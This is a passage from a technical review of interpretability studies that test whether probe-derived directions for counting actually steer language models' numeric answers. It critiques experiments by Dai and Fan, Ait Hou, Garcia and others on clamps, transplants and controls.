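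Ridge regression raised the average $R^2$ over 14 properties from 0.71 to 0.74. Elabid and colleagues still preferred ordinary regression for steering, arguing that the ridge penalty can shrink or rotate the weight vector. But they compared the two methods only on $R^2$, and their argument is weak on its own. In the two-coordinate example, ridge rotates the vector towards the count mean, which makes an otherwise useless edit effective for a component that reads $h_1 + h_2$.

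Their comparison of three versions of the model is more informative, because it shows that equal probe scores can go with very different degrees of control. Two of the versions encoded the share of carbon atoms with only single bonds almost equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.78 for both. In one, moving along the probe direction raised the share quickly until it levelled off. In the other, the decoded molecule mostly stayed the same near the starting point and then changed abruptly, and the probe direction was not clearly better than a random one.

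The third version includes a case close to counting. A probe predicted the number of non-hydrogen atoms with an $R^2$ of 0.975, and moving along the probe direction produced larger molecules. The atom count is also almost perfectly correlated with the length of the text description (0.976). When Elabid and colleagues subtracted from the label whatever length and three other text statistics could predict, the $R^2$ fell to 0.66. They think the successful steering shows that the model encodes more than length. But an edit that only lengthened the description would also add atoms, so the steering result can't show whether the probe direction encodes atom count or length.

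*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses partial least squares, a form of regression, to find directions that encode facts learned in training, such as a person's year of birth. Moving the state along these directions made the model give earlier or later years. The first partial least squares direction is proportional to $s$, so the method is closer to a count-mean step than to a lightly penalised ridge probe.

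None of this work compares ridge and count-mean directions on the same counting prompts. The safest design is to test both, because we would also expect a null result from the probe direction alone if the model used the count but the probe had found a filter.

### A fair steering test

In most steering work, researchers have to search for a steering strength that changes the text without ruining it, using prompts separate from those in the test. Wu and colleagues choose the strength on five instructions and test it on five others. Counting has a natural unit, so a researcher can request a shift of $\delta$ items, with $\delta$ from −8 to +8 for example, and measure how much the answer changes.

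Dai and Fan summarise such a test by the slope of the answer's change on $\delta$. A slope of 1 means that the answer follows the request on average, and a slope of 0 means that the edit has no systematic effect. The slope needs a plot beside it, though. Suppose that requests of −4, −2, +2 and +4 change the answer by 0, 0, 0 and +9. The slope is

$$\frac{(-4)\cdot 0 + (-2)\cdot 0 + 2\cdot 0 + 4\cdot 9}{16 + 4 + 4 + 16} = 0.9$$

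although the model never gives the requested number. The share of exact hits would expose this.

The tokenizer can also hide an effect, because an edit that changes the answer from 12 to 14 may leave the first token unchanged. The test should use counts below 10 or targets with a different first digit. It also helps to record the scores of the answer tokens, since a small edit can raise the target number's score without making it the highest.

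Every dose should be compared with an edit of the same length, at the same place, in a random direction. Dai and Fan also try random directions at four times the length. When they shifted the count at the item positions of gpt-oss-20b, the slope at one layer was 0.34, but a random direction produced a slope of 0.20 at the same layer.

A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction a later layer is likely to use, so it mainly tests whether the size of the edit disturbs the model. A harder control uses a direction in which real states vary. For some experiments, Dai and Fan draw random subspaces from the span of the count states. Another option is to use the weights of a probe fitted to shuffled counts, because they are also a combination of real activation vectors. A probe for prompt length tests whether an edit along the length direction changes the answer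 as much as an edit along the count direction.

A sham edit goes through the whole procedure but writes the model's own states back. It should change nothing, so any change means there is a bug in the software. It also shows how often the model gives the intended answer without a real edit. On a task where Dai and Fan ask for the location of objects after several swaps, their edit produced the intended wrong location in 28 to 59% of questions. The sham edit produced it in 13 to 39%, so not all of those answers can be attributed to the real edit.

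An edit meant to correct miscounts also has to be tested on prompts the model already answers correctly. If a model is right on 70 of 100 prompts, an edit that corrects 20 of the 30 errors but breaks 20 correct answers leaves accuracy at 70%. Another check is to test the edit on prompts where the model only has to copy a number. Dai and Fan run copying and retrieval tasks with the same integer answers to find out whether a part of the state is specific to counting or would affect any number the model prints.

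Finally, the size of the edit needs to be compared with the real differences between counts, because a clamp may change the state far less than real items do. In one of Dai and Fan's models, a clamp of twenty counts at the last layer moved the state by 57% of the distance between genuine count states, so a null result there can't be explained by a negligible edit.

However, distance alone can be misleading. Dai and Fan also report that the coordinate along the probe direction accounts for only 3 to 9% of the squared difference between two count states. That corresponds to 17 to 30% of the distance, so the 57% presumably refers to states less than twenty counts apart. The clamp leaves more than nine tenths of the squared difference between real count states unchanged, and the model may read the count from that part.

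### Straight steps and curved states

Adding a multiple of one vector moves the state along a straight line. If the average states for successive counts lie on a curve, a large step takes the state off the curve even when the step's direction is correct on average.

Suppose the counts from 1 to 9 lie at equal intervals on a quarter circle, from $(1, 0)$ for one item to $(0, 1)$ for nine. The average step is $d = (-1, 1)/8$, and a ridge probe fitted to these states points the same way. Starting from the state for 5, four steps lead to

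$$(0.71,\, 0.71) + 4d = (0.21,\, 1.21)$$

instead of $(0, 1)$. The error is 0.29, compared with a distance of 0.77 between the states for 5 and 9. If the next block rescales the vector to length one, the state returns to the circle, but at the position for about 8.1 items. A later layer that reads the angle would then make the model undershoot, although it uses the count exactly as the experimenter assumed. Without the rescaling, the later layers would receive a state that no real list produces, and their response is hard to predict.

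Dai and Fan's results suggest that the count states in real models are far from lying on a straight line. At the last layer they edited, it took between 8 and 32 directions to reproduce 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state with one from a different count, whereas one direction would be enough if the states lay on a straight line.

They also moved the state gradually from one count to another along the straight line between them. In 79 pairs, at least one possible first token lay between those of the two answers. An intermediate token scored highest at some point in only seven of these pairs. The rest switched directly from the old answer to the new one, about halfway along. Moving from the state for 20 towards the state for 60 therefore doesn't normally make the model print 40 on the way.

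The difference between two specific averages, $\mu_t - \mu_n$, avoids part of the problem, because it ends on the curve for an average prompt. It requires enough prompts at both counts, and it can't go beyond the counts in the data. For their edits at the item positions, Dai and Fan use a version with several directions. If $P$ projects onto the main directions in which the average state changes with the count, the edit is

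$$h' = h - P h + P \mu_{i+\delta}$$

where $i$ is the running count at that item. This replaces the whole count-related part of the state with the corresponding part for a count that is higher by $\delta$, and it leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The cost is a less specific test. With 8 to 32 directions in $P$, the edit can also change the apparent length or position of the list, so a successful result says less about the single direction that a ridge probe finds.

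## Steering at the answer position

The first token of the answer depends only on the last-layer state at the answer position, so editing that state directly tests whether a ridge probe's direction affects what the model prints. Dai and Fan ran this test with rows of identical items on the six open-weight models they had probed. They edited the state at the same four depths, from about a quarter of the way through the network to the final layer.

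### Clamps and steps

One edit moved the hidden state along the ridge direction until the probe returned a target count. The targets ranged from counts the model handles reliably to slightly beyond them. The other edit added multiples of the average change in the hidden state per item. If the model's answer depended on the state's position along either direction, setting that position to match a count of 40 on a 20-item prompt would make the model print a number close to 40.

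Steering at the answer position left the answer unchanged at nearly every layer of every model. Random directions had no effect either, even at four times the length. The edits could be large, as in the twenty-count clamp described earlier.

The exception is gpt-oss-120b. At its last two edited layers, extreme targets (near or past the model's counting capacity) occasionally changed the answer, but always to the same value. A model that used the coordinate as a count would have given different answers for different targets. The output matrix may explain this more simply. At the last layer, adding $\alpha v$ to the state changes the score of token $t$ by an amount proportional to $\alpha\, u_t \cdot v$, if we ignore the normalisation. As $\alpha$ grows, the token with the largest $u_t \cdot v$ eventually has the highest score, and this token is the same for every large target.

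The experiments at this position used about 1,500 generations, roughly 60 per model and layer across all types of edit. That is enough to rule out that the answer tracks the target, but a rare effect could have gone unnoticed.

The null result for the average step matters more than the one for the clamp, because the two-coordinate example showed that a ridge direction can predict the count perfectly and still do nothing as an edit, even in a model that uses the count. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found evidence of a similar split outside counting. They built a family of directions that runs from a noise-cancelling discriminant to the plain mean difference, much like the directions produced by raising the ridge penalty in the example. In three models, they tested how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment, and how well it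 steered when side effects were held at a fixed level. The best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the best steering direction tended to be closer to the mean difference.

If Dai and Fan had tried only the clamp, the probe could have been at fault. The average step mostly rules this out, though a step of many items can still move the state off the curve where real count states lie.

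### Replacing the whole state

A null result at a layer means little unless another edit at the same place could have changed the answer. Dai and Fan checked whether one could by running a donor prompt with a different count and copying its state at the answer position into a base prompt.

Replacing the base prompt's last-layer state with the donor's produced the donor's first answer token in 20 of 20 trials in every model. This mainly confirms that the software works, because the first token depends only on that state. In models that write 37 as "3" and "7", a last-layer edit at this position controls only the "3", which is why Dai and Fan compare first tokens. At early layers, the same replacement did no better than chance, apparently because later layers rebuild the answer from other positions and don't use the inserted state. The table gives the first layer at which the replacement produced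 the donor's answer in at least 80% of trials.

| Model | Layers | First layer where the whole state carries the answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 20 |
| gemma-4-26b | 30 | 28 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 52 | 49 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40 | 35 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 80 | 68 |

This limits what the clamp results can show about the ridge direction. In five of the models, three quarters of the depth still comes before the layer in the table, so only the last edited layer comes after it. In gpt-oss-120b, the last two edited layers come after it. So 17 of the 24 combinations of model and layer are at depths where even replacing the entire state often failed to change the answer, and a clamp along any direction had little chance of changing it. The evidence against the ridge direction comes from the other seven combinations, two of which are the layers where gpt-oss-120b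 sometimes jumped to its fixed value.

Dai and Fan then split the donor state into its coordinate along the ridge direction and everything else. When they copied the donor state but set the ridge coordinate back to the base prompt's value, the models gave the donor's answer about as often as with the full state. When they copied only the ridge coordinate, no model gave the donor's answer at any depth.

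The toy model with an "exact" and a "rough" coordinate, which prints the rough one, gives the same pattern. Take a base state of (7, 6) and a donor state of (9, 8):

| Transplant | Resulting state | Model prints |
|---|---|---|
| Whole donor state | (9, 8) | 8 |
| Donor state with the exact coordinate reset | (7, 8) | 8 |
| Base state with the donor's exact coordinate | (9, 6) | 6 |

Dai and Fan's split of the donor state doesn't establish that the remainder is "nonlinear", as they label it in one figure. The remainder contains everything perpendicular to one direction, and that could include other directions along which the count rises linearly. In the toy model, for example, the part that carries the answer is another linear coordinate.

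The ridge coordinate holds less than a tenth of the squared difference between two count states, so a transplant that resets only this coordinate is still nearly a full transplant, and its success is unsurprising. Transplanting the ridge coordinate alone fails, which is more informative because it shows that this coordinate is not enough to change the answer. Dai and Fan conclude only that the linear coordinate doesn't carry the answer, which leaves open what does.

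### The output rows of the answer tokens

To find out, they ran about 27,000 further generations at the last two edited layers, on their larger set of prompts with varied items and delimiters. For each candidate set of directions, they moved only the part of the donor state that lies within it:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $P$ projects onto the chosen directions. A transplant succeeds if the model prints the donor's first token. Each model had 14 to 17 donors whose first token differed from the base prompt's. In a separate test, Dai and Fan replaced the state's component along the chosen directions with its average and counted how many of 20 answers stayed the same. The table shows the results at the last layer.

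| Directions | Donor answers carried | Answers left after removal (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge probe direction | none | 20 |
| Periodic number codes | none | 20 |
| Output rows of the answer tokens | all in five models, none in gemma-4-26b | 0 to 6 |
| Everything perpendicular to those rows | none | – |
| Top 16 directions of the count averages | at least 90% of the full effect in five models | 2 to 16 |

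The output rows of the answer tokens, which the model uses to score "1", "2" and so on, carry the answer without any fitting. They account for only 1 to 26% of the squared difference, and the rest is perpendicular to them. So the ridge direction's small share can't by itself explain why it fails.

But much of this result follows from algebra, as Dai and Fan partly acknowledge. Let $u_t$ be the output row of answer token $t$, rescaled to include the weights of the final normalisation. The projection leaves $u_t$ unchanged, so

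$$u_t \cdot h' = u_t \cdot h_{\text{base}} + u_t \cdot (h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{base}}) = u_t \cdot h_{\text{donor}}$$

At the last layer, every answer token therefore gets the score it had in the donor run, up to a common normalisation factor that doesn't affect their ranking. So the donor's answer must rank first among them. For the same reason, the perpendicular remainder can't change their ranking.

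The removal test has a similar problem. It gives every prompt the same average component along the output rows, so the same answer token always ranks first among the answers. The few answers that survived may just have happened to match that token.

The algebra doesn't guarantee that an answer token outscores the rest of the vocabulary, and gemma-4-26b, with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, differs on this point. After the transplant, the correct digit outscored the other digits for all 17 donors, but the model printed something that wasn't a digit. Directions that Dai and Fan had fitted to tell the digits apart transferred 88% of the donors' answers. These directions follow differences between real states, so they may disturb the scores of non-digit tokens less.

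Dai and Fan also repeated the tests on two tasks that produce the same integers without counting. In one, the model copies a number from the prompt. In the other, it looks up the value of a named key in a short list. At the last layer, the results matched those for counting, including the exception for gemma-4-26b. Whole-state transplants also began to work late in the network for all three tasks. In llama-3.3-70b, they worked from layer 68 for counting and copying and from layer 65 for lookup. The starting layers differed most in muse-glimmer-30b, at 49 for counting, 43 for copying and 39 for lookup. The output rows therefore affect how the model prints numbers in general, so steering successfully through them is not evidence of anything specific to counts.

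Results from the middle of gpt-oss-120b are more informative about counting because later blocks still transform the state, so algebra alone doesn't determine the outcome. From layer 20 to layer 26, the output rows carried at most 6% of the donors' answers, while the perpendicular remainder carried 56 to 75%. At layer 27 the answer moved into the output rows. The model seems to hold its answer in another form for several layers before converting it into token scores. The ridge coordinate alone didn't carry the answer in those layers either.

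The directions in which the average state changes with the count do better than the ridge direction, but only when several are used together. Reaching half of the full effect took 2 to 16 of them, depending on the model. The choice of directions matters, because random directions from the same span reached half of the effect only when they covered all of its dimensions, and removing 16 random ones changed no answers. However, the averages come only from correctly answered prompts, so the directions may just encode the answer the model is about to print.

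### Periodic number codes

A model doesn't have to represent a number as a position on a line. It could also use positions on a clock face, and Dai and Fan cite earlier studies that found such codes in models doing arithmetic. With a period of 10, the number $n$ becomes the pair

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right)$$

so 27 and 37 share a position, and adding 3 turns the pair by 108 degrees. A straight-line probe would miss most of this structure, and a clamp along its direction would leave the clock position mostly unchanged. This made periodic codes a plausible explanation for the failed clamps.

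Dai and Fan fitted probes for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The period-10 code was readable at the last layer in all six models, but only two models had a code more accurate than a version computed from the ordinary linear readout. They then rotated the state's period-10 pair by the angle for one to nine extra items. The answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the count implied by the rotation. Rotating a random plane changed the answer just as often.

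This null result is more convincing for models that write a two-digit number such as 37 as one token than for models that write it as two. A period-10 code holds the last digit of the count, but in the two-token models a last-layer edit at the answer position can change only the first digit. The rotation therefore couldn't have worked in those models for counts of 10 or more.

In gemma-4-26b and muse-glimmer-30b, the code for the last digit is strongest three quarters of the way through the layers, and no edit at that depth changed the answer. The whole state doesn't yet carry the answer there, so the failed edits aren't evidence against the digit code in particular.

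### Steering lists with class means

Ait Hou and colleagues did manage to change counts by steering. They worked on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words, which Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B often miscount as a nearby even number. For a list with $N$ items that the model counted as $\hat y$, they added

$$\beta\,(\mu_N - \mu_{\hat y}), \qquad \beta \in \{2, 4, 8\}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average state at the answer position for lists with count $c$. The best settings corrected about 33% of these errors in Qwen2.5-32B, 43% in Qwen2.5-14B and 28% in Gemma. These rates are slightly optimistic, because they are the best of several settings.

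The protocol lists layers 49 and 52, which exist only in Qwen2.5-32B, a 64-layer model. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers and Gemma 2 27B has 46, so the edits to those two models must have been at other layers.

The averages come from the answer position, but Ait Hou and colleagues add the vector at the last position on every pass of the generation. On the first pass that is the answer position, and on the next it is the "1" that the model has just printed, from which it predicts the second digit. Since 11 and 12 share their first token, correcting 12 to 11 means changing the second digit, and either edit could be responsible for that change.

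This does not necessarily contradict Dai and Fan, whose steps along the average change had no effect, because the edits differed in size and purpose. Ait Hou and colleagues used the true count to choose each vector, and their smallest edit was twice the full difference between the two averages.

If the averages are grouped by true count, as seems likely, the edit also doesn't restore the correct count. On an 11-item list that Qwen counts as 12, the probe usually returns about 11 already. Adding $\beta(\mu_{11} - \mu_{12})$ lowers this reading by about $\beta$, to roughly 9, 7 or 3, yet the model prints "11" more often. The vector may simply lower the score of the wrong digit relative to the right one, which wouldn't require the model to read a count from that direction.

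Ait Hou and colleagues used random directions of the same length as a control, but the main results don't include correction rates for them. For each model, they also steered 40 prompts it had answered correctly, pushing each away from the nearest number that the model tends to favour. This made 26 of Gemma's 40 answers wrong, reducing its accuracy on these prompts from 100% to 35%.

The paper describes this as a zero-sum trade-off, but for Gemma it may be worse. Gemma answered 204 of the 520 probe prompts correctly and made 112 errors on lists of 11, 13 or 15 items. If steering fixed and broke answers at the same rates across all of these, it would correct about 31 of the errors and break about 133 of the correct answers. This comparison is rough because the vectors differ between the two groups, but the edit is clearly too crude to count as a repair.

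They also tried a probe-based edit that replaced the probe's reading with the target count, and they report no effect. If the target was the true count, this adds little to Dai and Fan's null result, because the probe usually returns that count already.

Steering has also improved counting in vision-language models. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic probe with a separate weight vector for each count from 1 to 9. They then shifted the state at the last prompt token along the difference between the vector for the true count and the vector for the model's answer. This raised accuracy above the baseline on all four of their synthetic image sets, whereas steering along random directions lowered it.

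So some directions from a count probe can change an answer, at least when the probe has a vector for each count and the experimenter already knows the correct count. However, the edits were large. The ratio of an edit's length to the state's length is $\alpha/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the number of coordinates and the strength $\alpha$ ranged from 5 to 65. For a state with 1,000 coordinates, the edit is between 16% and 206% of the state's length. With edits this large, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model normally relies on the direction.

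### Diagnostic Probe Steering

Garcia reports much higher success with a method called Diagnostic Probe Steering. It is the method, mentioned earlier, of writing a probe's estimate into the scores of the digit tokens, so despite its name it doesn't steer the residual stream. The layer-2 probe for Qwen3-8B returns an estimate $\hat c$, the model runs to the end as usual, and each digit's score then gets a bonus:

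$$z_k \;\to\; z_k + \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat c - k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 9$$

In the soft version, with $\sigma = 0.5$, most of the bonus goes to the digit nearest the probe's estimate. The hard version rounds the estimate and adds 100 to the score of that digit only.

| Method on entity counting | Accuracy, digit tokens only |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 13.7% |
| Soft version | 13.2% |
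| Hard version | 98.7% |
| Rounding the probe's estimate, without the model's answer | 98.7% |

The last two rows match because the hard version simply outputs the probe's estimate. Adding 100 to a token's score outweighs any normal difference between token scores, so the model's own scores no longer affect the answer. An ordinary program that counted the cats and added 100 to the right digit's score would also reach close to 100%, but that would not be evidence that the model had been using the program. In one of Garcia's earlier runs, adding 100 to the score of the true count's digit did give 100%.

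The 98.7% result therefore shows that the count is decodable from the answer position at layer 2. Because the method bypasses all the later layers, it can't test whether they use the probe direction. To find out, Garcia would have to clamp the layer-2 state along the probe direction and let the rest of the network run.

Replacing the probe's weights with a random vector doesn't supply the missing evidence. In the earlier run, the soft version scored 96.3% with the real probe and 11.3% with a random vector, the same as the unmodified model. The random vector fails because it doesn't predict the count, so there is no correct estimate to write into the scores. The comparison therefore tests, again, how well the probe can read the count.

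The soft version's 13.2% is harder to interpret. Garcia attributes it to a space, newline or other non-digit token scoring highest in the full vocabulary, with the bonus too small to lift a digit above it. This does happen when the model generates freely. Accuracy was 4.4% with a bonus of $\alpha = 10$ and 72.4% with $\alpha = 20$, and in 83.5% of the remaining errors the model printed something else before its first digit. But the 13.2% appears among results that compare only the nine digit tokens, where a newline can't score highest.

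The bonus should have been large enough for the correct digit to beat the other digits. With $\alpha = 10$ and a probe error of 0.18, which is typical of this probe, the correct digit gains 9.4 and its closest neighbour gains 2.6. The correct digit would then lose to another digit only if the model preferred that digit by a wide margin, and the 96.3% from the earlier run suggests that it usually doesn't. The cause of the 13.2% is unclear because the two runs used different prompts and random seeds, and possibly different steering strengths. Whatever the cause, the low score is poor evidence about whether the model uses the probe direction.

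The same problem is more obvious in Qwen3-14B. Garcia tried ten layers and strengths up to 200, and accuracy never exceeded 28.7%, against a baseline of 24.5%, although the probes reached an $R^2$ of 1.0 from layer 25 onwards. Garcia attributes this to a sharper misalignment between the probe direction and the digit rows of the output matrix. But the method adds its bonus after the output matrix has been applied, so this misalignment can't weaken the bonus. With a strength of 200 and an error of 0.18, the correct digit would gain 187 and its neighbour 52, and the model's own scores could hardly reverse that lead. More likely, the probe's estimates were far off on the test prompts, or the software didn't apply the bonus as described.

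## Steering at item positions and in other settings

In five of the six models that Dai and Fan edited, even the whole state at the answer position carried the answer only in roughly the last quarter of the layers. In earlier layers, the model must store the count elsewhere, most likely at the items. Later layers can then read it from there and override any edit made at the answer position.

### How later layers undo an edit

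Suppose a hypothetical 24-layer model counts seven fruits. By layer 8, the vector at the last fruit encodes the count, 7. An attention head in layer 14 copies this count to the answer position, and the remaining layers turn the copy into the token "7". From layer 5 onwards, the answer position also encodes a separate 7, derived from the prompt's length, that the model never uses. A ridge probe can read this 7 at layer 6, but changing it does not affect the answer. The table shows what the model prints if a researcher changes the count at one position to 9.

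| Edited position | Edit at layer 6 | Edit at layer 10 | Edit at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Last fruit | 7 | 9 | 7 |

The edit at the last fruit fails at layer 6 because the model hasn't finished counting and still writes its own count of 7 by layer 8. It fails at layer 20 because the answer position already has a copy of the count. The layers at which an edit can work therefore depend on the position. In a real model, several heads may copy parts of the count at different layers, so an edit at one layer may change the answer by less than intended.

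### Shifting the running count

Dai and Fan looked for such a range of layers in rows of identical items. They used the edit described earlier, which replaces only the part of an item's state that lies in the main count directions (8 to 32, depending on the model). They took the replacement states for every running count, up to somewhat past the model's capacity, from one run on a long row.

In a row of 20 items with a shift of δ = +4, an edit that starts halfway along replaces the part of the eleventh item's state that lies in these directions with the corresponding part from the fifteenth item. The twelfth item gets its replacement from the sixteenth, and so on up to the last item, which gets its replacement from the twenty-fourth. A model that read its answer from the last item would print 24.

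The shifts ranged from −8 to +8, on rows between 35% and 90% of each model's capacity. The edits started a quarter, half or three quarters of the way along the row and were made at four depths. The table shows how much the answer changed per item of requested shift, at the layers where each model responded most.

| Model | Edited layer | Slope (95% interval) | Random direction | Answer position only | Past capacity |
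|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.53) | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 of 24 | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.45) | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.28) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| gemma-4-26b | 14 of 30 | 0.52 (0.33 to 0.74) | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 12 of 52 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.14) | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 19 of 40 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.06) | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
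| llama-3.3-70b | 19 of 80 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first three models, steering for four more items raised the answer by 0.8 to 2.1 on average. The evidence is clearest for gpt-oss-20b at layer 11 and for gpt-oss-120b, where the controls had almost no effect. In gemma-4-26b, a random direction had a slope of −0.24, nearly half the size of the real effect. Its opposite sign, which Dai and Fan point out, is arbitrary, because reversing the direction would give an equally random one with a slope of about +0.24. They used only one fixed random direction, so it is also unclear how much slopes vary between random directions.

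The edit changes much more than a clamp along one ridge direction would. The chosen directions account for 64 to 99.9% of the variance in the item states, so in some models the edit replaces nearly all the variation between items. The result shows that three models use a quantity in the item states that increases along the row. It doesn't show whether they read that quantity along the probe's direction, or whether it is a count or a position, since the two are the same in a uniform row.

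The effect of depth mostly fits the toy example. At the first edited layer, the slope was close to zero in every model, presumably because later layers rebuilt the count from the tokens. It was also zero once the answer had formed at the answer position. But in gemma-4-26b, three quarters of the way through the network, shifting the items no longer worked and replacing the whole state at the answer position didn't yet work reliably. At that depth, the count may be stored at tokens between the items and the answer position, such as the formatting tokens after the list, or in several places at once.

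The other three models may respond only at layers that Dai and Fan didn't edit. In llama-3.3-70b, for example, the edited layers are about 20 apart. Dai and Fan also suggest that these models may compute the count through a mechanism that the edit doesn't affect.

Past the counting capacity, the slope was at most 0.10 in every model. In gemma-4-26b, a random shift of the same size now moved the answer strongly, so these states seem easy to disturb but hard to steer. On rows past the capacity, Dai and Fan also compressed the running counts so that the last item received the highest count the model handles reliably. Only gemma-4-26b responded, printing the compressed count.

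### Transplanting the last few items

In a related experiment, Dai and Fan tested whether a model counts new items starting from the count at the items before them. They ran a recipient row of, for example, 20 items and a donor row of 30, and replaced the states of the recipient's last eight items with those of the donor's last eight, in every layer from layer 8 upwards. The recipient's text and its earlier items did not change. They then appended more items, for example five, and asked for the count. The text would now contain 25 items, but a model that continues from the transplanted states would print 35.

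They chose the number of transplanted items and the first edited layer on one set of examples and tested them on another. With eight items transplanted, gpt-oss-20b gave the predicted count in 10 of 13 cases and was within one of it in 12. With twelve, gemma-4-26b gave the predicted count in 9 of 20 cases, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 7 of 18 with a transplant from layer 5 upwards. These samples are small, and the 95% interval for gpt-oss-20b runs from 50% to 100%.

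The controls rule out several simple explanations. Writing the recipient's own states back changed none of the 13 answers in gpt-oss-20b. Transplants from a donor with the same count but different padding left all eight answers unchanged, so inserting states from another prompt doesn't by itself change the answer. When the states came from the middle of the donor row, the answer matched the running count at those items instead of the donor's total. In gemma-4-26b, this happened in 37 of 45 cases.

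Gemma-4-26b answered exactly in all nine cases where the transplant lowered the count or left it the same. In all eleven cases where the transplant raised the count, the answer was off by at least one item. Testing only transplants that lowered the count would therefore have shown no errors in this model.

Transplants of one, two or four items had no effect in gpt-oss-20b, so the last item's state alone doesn't set the running count for new items. The transplant that did have an effect worked on every calibration example when it started at any layer from 2 to 8, and on none when it started at layer 9 or later. The count must therefore reach new items at around layer 9. Shifting the items changed the final answer at later layers, 11 and 17, so the model seems to pass the count along the row of items before moving it to the answer position.

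The same kind of edit also works on information other than counts. Dai and Fan applied it in gemma-4-26b to the task with swapped objects, and it moved some answers towards the donor's locations. The model still reported the text of the first swap correctly in all 48 histories of every condition. With reasoning on, it went through the history again and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 edited runs. An edited state has little influence if the model can work out the information again from the text.

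### CountScope and continued counting

*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) also reports finding counts at item positions, using shorter lists. Its tool, CountScope, needs no probe. It copies one token's activation into a placeholder in a short prompt that asks how many items there are, then reads the count from the model's answer. The table gives the average probability that Qwen2.5 7B assigned to an item's correct position in the original list.

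| Item position | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word repeated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Different words | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

On lists of different words, CountScope mostly returns the wrong number from the sixth word on, though Hasani and colleagues describe these results as slightly weaker. The model is still 100% accurate on such lists of up to nine words when prompted for the total. CountScope may lose information when it moves a state from one prompt to another, or the model may get the total from somewhere other than the single word that CountScope reads.

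They also tested which part of the prompt the answer depends on. When the question followed the list, setting the list's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.73, compared with 0.03 for the question's activations. Zeroing the last item alone lowered it by 0.95. Activations are never all zero in normal use, so some of this drop could come from disrupting the model in general. Swapping the list activations between two prompts is a better test, and it changed the answer to the other prompt's count.

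Their continued-counting experiment resembles the transplants of Dai and Fan. They replaced the first $k$ items of a target list with the last $k$ items of a source list and let the model process the rest. If the source has five apples, the target has six and $k = 2$, the two patched apples carry the counts 4 and 5, and the remaining four should continue with 6, 7, 8 and 9. The expected answer is

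$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k = 5 + 6 - 2 = 9$$

In their supplement, Hasani and colleagues report the average probability of the expected answer for different kinds of patch, using prompts that put the question first.

| Patched tokens | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One item | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Two items and the comma | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Two items without the comma | 0.58 | 0.17 |
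| Only the comma | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Three items and the commas | 1.00 | 0.86 |

As in gpt-oss-20b, one item isn't enough. The comma also matters, and in Llama 3 it has more effect than the two items together. Llama 3 also depends on commas for ordinary counting. Without them, its accuracy on lists of one repeated word falls from 94% to 25%, while Qwen2.5 still counts every list correctly.

This may explain why three models barely responded to Dai and Fan's shift. Dai and Fan appear to have edited only the item tokens, so the commas between the items kept the original running count. The edit would not change the count in a model that relies mainly on commas, and would shift it only part of the way in a model that uses both. Repeating the shift on both the items and the commas would test this explanation.

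The order of the prompt also makes a large difference. When the question came after the list, patching items and commas gave the expected answer an average probability of only 0.10 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5 and 0.00 to 0.12 in Llama 3. The model may keep less of a running count before the question appears, which would make steering at the items less likely to work even if the model can count the list.

In another experiment, which appears to patch the last $k$ items instead of the first, the expected answer was the highest count left anywhere in the list:

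$$\max(N_{\text{source}},\; N_{\text{target}} - k)$$

With $k = 2$ and the question first, Qwen2.5 gave this answer an average probability of 0.91. A model that used only the most recent count would answer $N_{\text{source}}$, which matches the formula in 49 of the 64 combinations of list lengths, so its average could be at most 0.77 if all combinations had equal weight. Steering the count down at the last item may therefore have no effect while an earlier item still holds a higher count.

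Hasani and colleagues ran the closest experiment to steering with a vector. They computed the differences between average states at different positions in lists of fruit, then added these differences in a task with animals. Accuracy ranged from 54% to 81% and averaged 68%. The vectors aren't probe directions, and the accuracy figures come without a random-direction control. The transfer from fruit to animals does at least show that the vectors don't depend on one set of words.

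### A ridge direction at the last record

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) built on these steering results in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, which uses a ridge direction in a harder test. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, without reasoning, had to count records scattered through passages of about 10,000 tokens. Each record contains a city's name and a score.

To get the direction, they took the state at the end of every record in 20 passages with ten records each. They reduced these 200 states to 16 principal components, fitted a ridge regression to the running count and converted its weights back to the original coordinates. They then added the direction to every token of the last record in passages with three records, one layer at a time. The step was one standard deviation of the fitted states along the direction. For running counts from 1 to 10, this is roughly 2.9 records, so the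 edit was meant to raise the count from three to about six.

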